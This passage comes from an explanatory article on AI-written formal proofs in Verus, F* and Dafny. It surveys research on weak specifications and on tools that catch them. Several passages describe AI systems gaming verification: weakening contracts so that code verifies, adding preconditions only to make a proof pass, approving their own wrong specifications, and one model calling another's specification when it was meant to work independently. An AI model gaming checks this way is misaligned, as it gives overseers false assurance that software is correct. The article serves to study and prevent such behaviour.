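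He praises Verus for its speed, as it checks the whole project in three and a half minutes on a laptop. Iterators, closures, generic types and ordering caused him the most trouble, though he says Verus's developers have since fixed most of these problems. He estimates that the trusted base is two million lines, which includes Verus, its solver, the Rust compiler and libraries.

He thinks the main bottleneck is now reviewing specifications. "I really just read the specs," he says of his own reviews. By his count, a person still has to read about a third of the proved code, or roughly 48,000 lines. He gives no figure for how many contracts are too weak. The project is therefore strong evidence that AI can prove textbook algorithms in Verus, but weaker evidence that it specifies them correctly. The project also had a book explaining what each algorithm should do, which most software lacks.

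A similar project shows how a weak contract can go undetected. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (Swamy, 2026) describes more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs that AI wrote in F* and its extension Pulse for about 50 algorithms. About 5,000 of those lines are specifications that people need to review.

One of the algorithms is Kruskal's, which connects a network using the set of links with the lowest total weight. The project's catalogue gives the proved result as "forest of graph." A forest is any set of links without loops, so a program that returned no links would satisfy this contract. An AI compiled the catalogue, and Swamy warns readers not to rely on it, but if the entry is right, the contract has the same flaw as the limiter's.

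### Freezing the contract before writing the code

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, tested a procedure meant to stop an AI from weakening a contract to get its code accepted. The model receives a request in English and a function's name and types. It then works in four steps:

1. It breaks the request into single conditions and turns them into a contract.
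2. It compares the contract with the request and corrects any omissions it notices.
3. The system freezes the contract.
4. The model writes the code and uses the verifier's error messages to repair it. It may change the function body and the proof, but not the contract.

Freezing the specification prevents the model from deleting a difficult postcondition in step 4. It doesn't help if the postcondition was already missing after step 2, where the same model does the checking.

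The team therefore judged each contract against a list of conditions that people had written and the model never saw. Let g be a condition on the list and Φ some combination of clauses from the AI's contract. A solver checks one of two implications:

$$\Phi\Rightarrow g\ \ \text{(for a guarantee)}\qquad\qquad g\Rightarrow\Phi\ \ \text{(for a precondition)}$$

For the limiter, the list might contain the precondition 0 ≤ L and two guarantees, that r is in range and that r = t when t is in range. The contract that allows a constant 0 would score two out of three, because it does not imply the second guarantee.

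The score reverses the direction for preconditions so that a contract gets no credit for being too restrictive. But the formula lets the solver pick which clauses to use. An AI could write 0 ≤ L as one precondition and "t is in range" as another, and the solver could match the first and ignore the second. The limiter that returns t unchanged would then get a full score. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't rule out contracts that are too restrictive.

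These are the results for 100 Rust problems, with Verus as the verifier. "Simple" means that the model wrote a contract and then one program, with no checking or repair:

| Model | Simple: verified | Simple: verified with full contract | Four steps: verified | Four steps: verified with full contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 44 | 33 | 58 | 35 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 91 | 57 | 60 | 43 |
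| Qwen3.6-plus | 56 | 38 | 69 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96 | 68 | 97 | 73 |

Even with the four steps, between 25 and 40 percent of the verified programs had a contract that didn't cover the whole request. The real figure may be lower, because the score partly depends on wording. In one problem, a function removes the last element of a list. The simple contract described the remaining list in one equation, which may have implied both the new length and that the remaining elements were unchanged. It still lost a point that a longer contract gained by stating the two separately.

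With the four steps, Kimi's contracts covered more of the requests, but it verified only 60 programs instead of 91. More complete contracts are harder to prove, so an AI judged only by the verifier has an incentive to write weak ones.

Claude Sonnet 5 verified all 100 programs when the team gave it human-written contracts. For this model, the contract is now the difficult part.

### Tests that Verus has to prove

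*VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary unit tests to detect weak contracts. The user supplies a Rust data structure and a set of tests, and a language model adds the contracts and proofs. The model is not allowed to change the code or the tests.

Here is how a test could expose the weak limiter contract, even if the code itself is correct:

```rust
fn test_limit_speed() {
    let r = limit_speed(40, 100);
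    assert(r == 40);
}
```

The correct limiter would return 40 if someone ran it, but Verus has to prove the assertion from the contract alone, without running the test. The contract guarantees only that r is between −100 and 100, so the proof fails. VeriStruct then finds the function that the test called just before the failed assertion and prompts the model to strengthen that function's postcondition.

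A test can also expose a precondition that is too strict. If the contract required t to be in range, a test that calls `limit_speed(250, 100)` would fail to verify. If the test also asserted that the result is 100, it would fail even with the fuller limiter contract, because that contract still allows full reverse for a request of 250.

The team tested VeriStruct on eleven data structures, including a ring buffer, a search tree and a lock for threads. Using OpenAI's o1 model, it completed ten and verified 128 of 129 functions, including tests. The slowest took about 12 minutes. An ordinary coding agent using the newer Sonnet 4.5 completed eight.

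"Completed" means Verus could prove the code and the tests, so the result depends on how good the tests are. The team found it laborious to write thorough tests and used language models to help. If the AI that wrote the code also writes its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

### Comparing the remedies

Each way of checking a contract would let through a different mistake in the limiter:

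| Check | A mistake it would catch | A mistake it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the contract | The postconditions never mention t | One missing clause among thousands of lines |
| Verus proves tests from the contract | A request of 40 need not give 40 | Full reverse for a request of 250, if no test covers it |
| The contract must reject wrong programs | A function that always returns 0 verifies | The contract requires exactly the wrong speed |
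| A second AI writes its own contract | One AI caps a high request and the other stops the motor | Both AIs misread the request in the same way |

**Human review** is the only one of these that can compare a contract with wishes nobody has written down. But people have limited time, and *Intent Formalization* (2026) warns that many developers now accept AI-written code with little or no review. An AI reviewer is a poor substitute. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 191 of its own wrong specifications, it approved 49.

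Failed proofs can show reviewers where to look for gaps in a specification. When Liu and colleagues used AI to verify the Asterinas kernel, the AI repeatedly failed to prove one property of the memory-management code because the specification lacked two conditions, which a human expert then added. This works only when a gap makes a proof fail, so it would not reveal the gap in the weak limiter contract, which makes the proof easier.

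Testing a specification works well if the tests include wrong answers. Wang and colleagues deliberately weakened the postconditions of 415 contracts, and their test cases exposed 334 of them. When testing preconditions, each invalid input should break only one rule. If an input breaks two, the contract will still reject it after someone deletes one of the rules, so the test will miss the deletion.

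Programs known to be wrong can be generated automatically. *MutDafny* (Amaral and Mendes, 2025) describes a tool that makes small changes to Dafny programs and checks whether the altered programs still verify. If one does, the specification may be too weak. The tool ran on 794 real programs, and a manual check of some of the altered programs that still verified found five weak specifications.

Many of the surviving changes make no difference to the result, so the manual work was necessary. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) automates that step by looking for an input on which the original and altered programs disagree. One contract, for a function that counts how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, required only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 also verifies against this contract, although the original returns 462 for a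 ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

Their tool can also prove that a contract allows only one answer. The same idea would work in Verus:

```rust
let a = limit_speed(t, limit);
let b = limit_speed(t, limit);
assert(a == b);
```

Verus can prove the assertion only if the contract determines the result completely. The weak limiter contract allows 201 different results when L is 100, so the proof would fail. But a contract that wrongly required r = 0 for every request would pass, because it determines the result completely.

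Tests can catch mistakes that methods based on altered outputs miss. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a weak contract for a Dafny function that picks the odd numbers from a list. The contract didn't require the numbers to keep their original order. One such method accepted it, but tests rejected it.

A second specification is useful mainly when it disagrees with the first. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had pairs of models formalise the entry rules of 96 clinical trials, such as limits on age and blood pressure. Even when the same model filled both roles, the two versions agreed only 59 percent of the time. The strongest pair agreed 34 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement arose because one model had to follow the wording literally and the other had to interpret what the doctors meant.

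Agreement is weaker evidence, especially if the two models share information. When Maji gave both models the same list of facts already extracted from the text, they agreed on 50 of 52 documents. An error in that list would have gone into both versions. In another run, a model that was supposed to work independently called the other model's specification, and Dafny accepted the result.

For a speed limiter, the useful combination that takes the least effort is probably a few tests that a person writes from the requirements, plus a check that the contract allows only one result for each input. The tests would catch a contract that requires r = 0, and the check would catch one that leaves out a case. Larger programs need more judgement because their contracts are sometimes meant to allow several answers. For example, a route planner may return any of several equally short routes.

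### What a contract for hardware seldom states

All these checks compare a contract with a request, and a request for control software often leaves out facts about the machine.

Units are an obvious example. The number 100 in an `i32` could mean revolutions per minute or radians per second. If the engineers meant revolutions per minute and the motor's driver expects radians per second, the motor turns at about 955 revolutions per minute, and every proof about the limiter still holds. A programmer can find the right unit in the motor's documentation, then define a separate Rust type for each unit so that the compiler rejects a mix-up between parts of the program.

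The limiter's contract has no timing requirements. Verus can prove that a function finishes, but not that it finishes within a millisecond. Control engineers can work out how often the motor needs a new command and how old a sensor reading may be. The people responsible for the processor and operating system then have to show that the software meets those deadlines.

A faulty sensor can produce numbers that look normal. If a wheel sensor sticks at 0, a controller trying to reach a speed of 40 will keep adding power. The sensor's manufacturer may know how it usually fails, and safety engineers can decide what the vehicle should do in each case. The contract can then take the age of a reading and a second sensor's value as inputs, and require the motor to stop if the two sensors disagree.

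**Physical limits** often concern changes from one command to the next. The limiter may go from 100 to −100 in a single step, which could break a gearbox. Mechanical engineers can calculate or measure the largest safe change, and a contract can include it along with the previous speed:

```rust
ensures
    -limit <= r <= limit,
    prev - step <= r <= prev + step,
```

The two lines can now conflict. Suppose the vehicle is running at 100, the largest safe change is 5, and the limit suddenly drops to 50. The first line requires a speed of at most 50, and the second requires at least 95. No program can meet both, so Verus rejects every attempt.

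An AI could make the proof succeed by adding a precondition that the limit never drops so far at once, but the limit could still drop that far on the road. The vehicle's engineers have to decide whether to risk the gearbox or exceed the new limit for a few steps.
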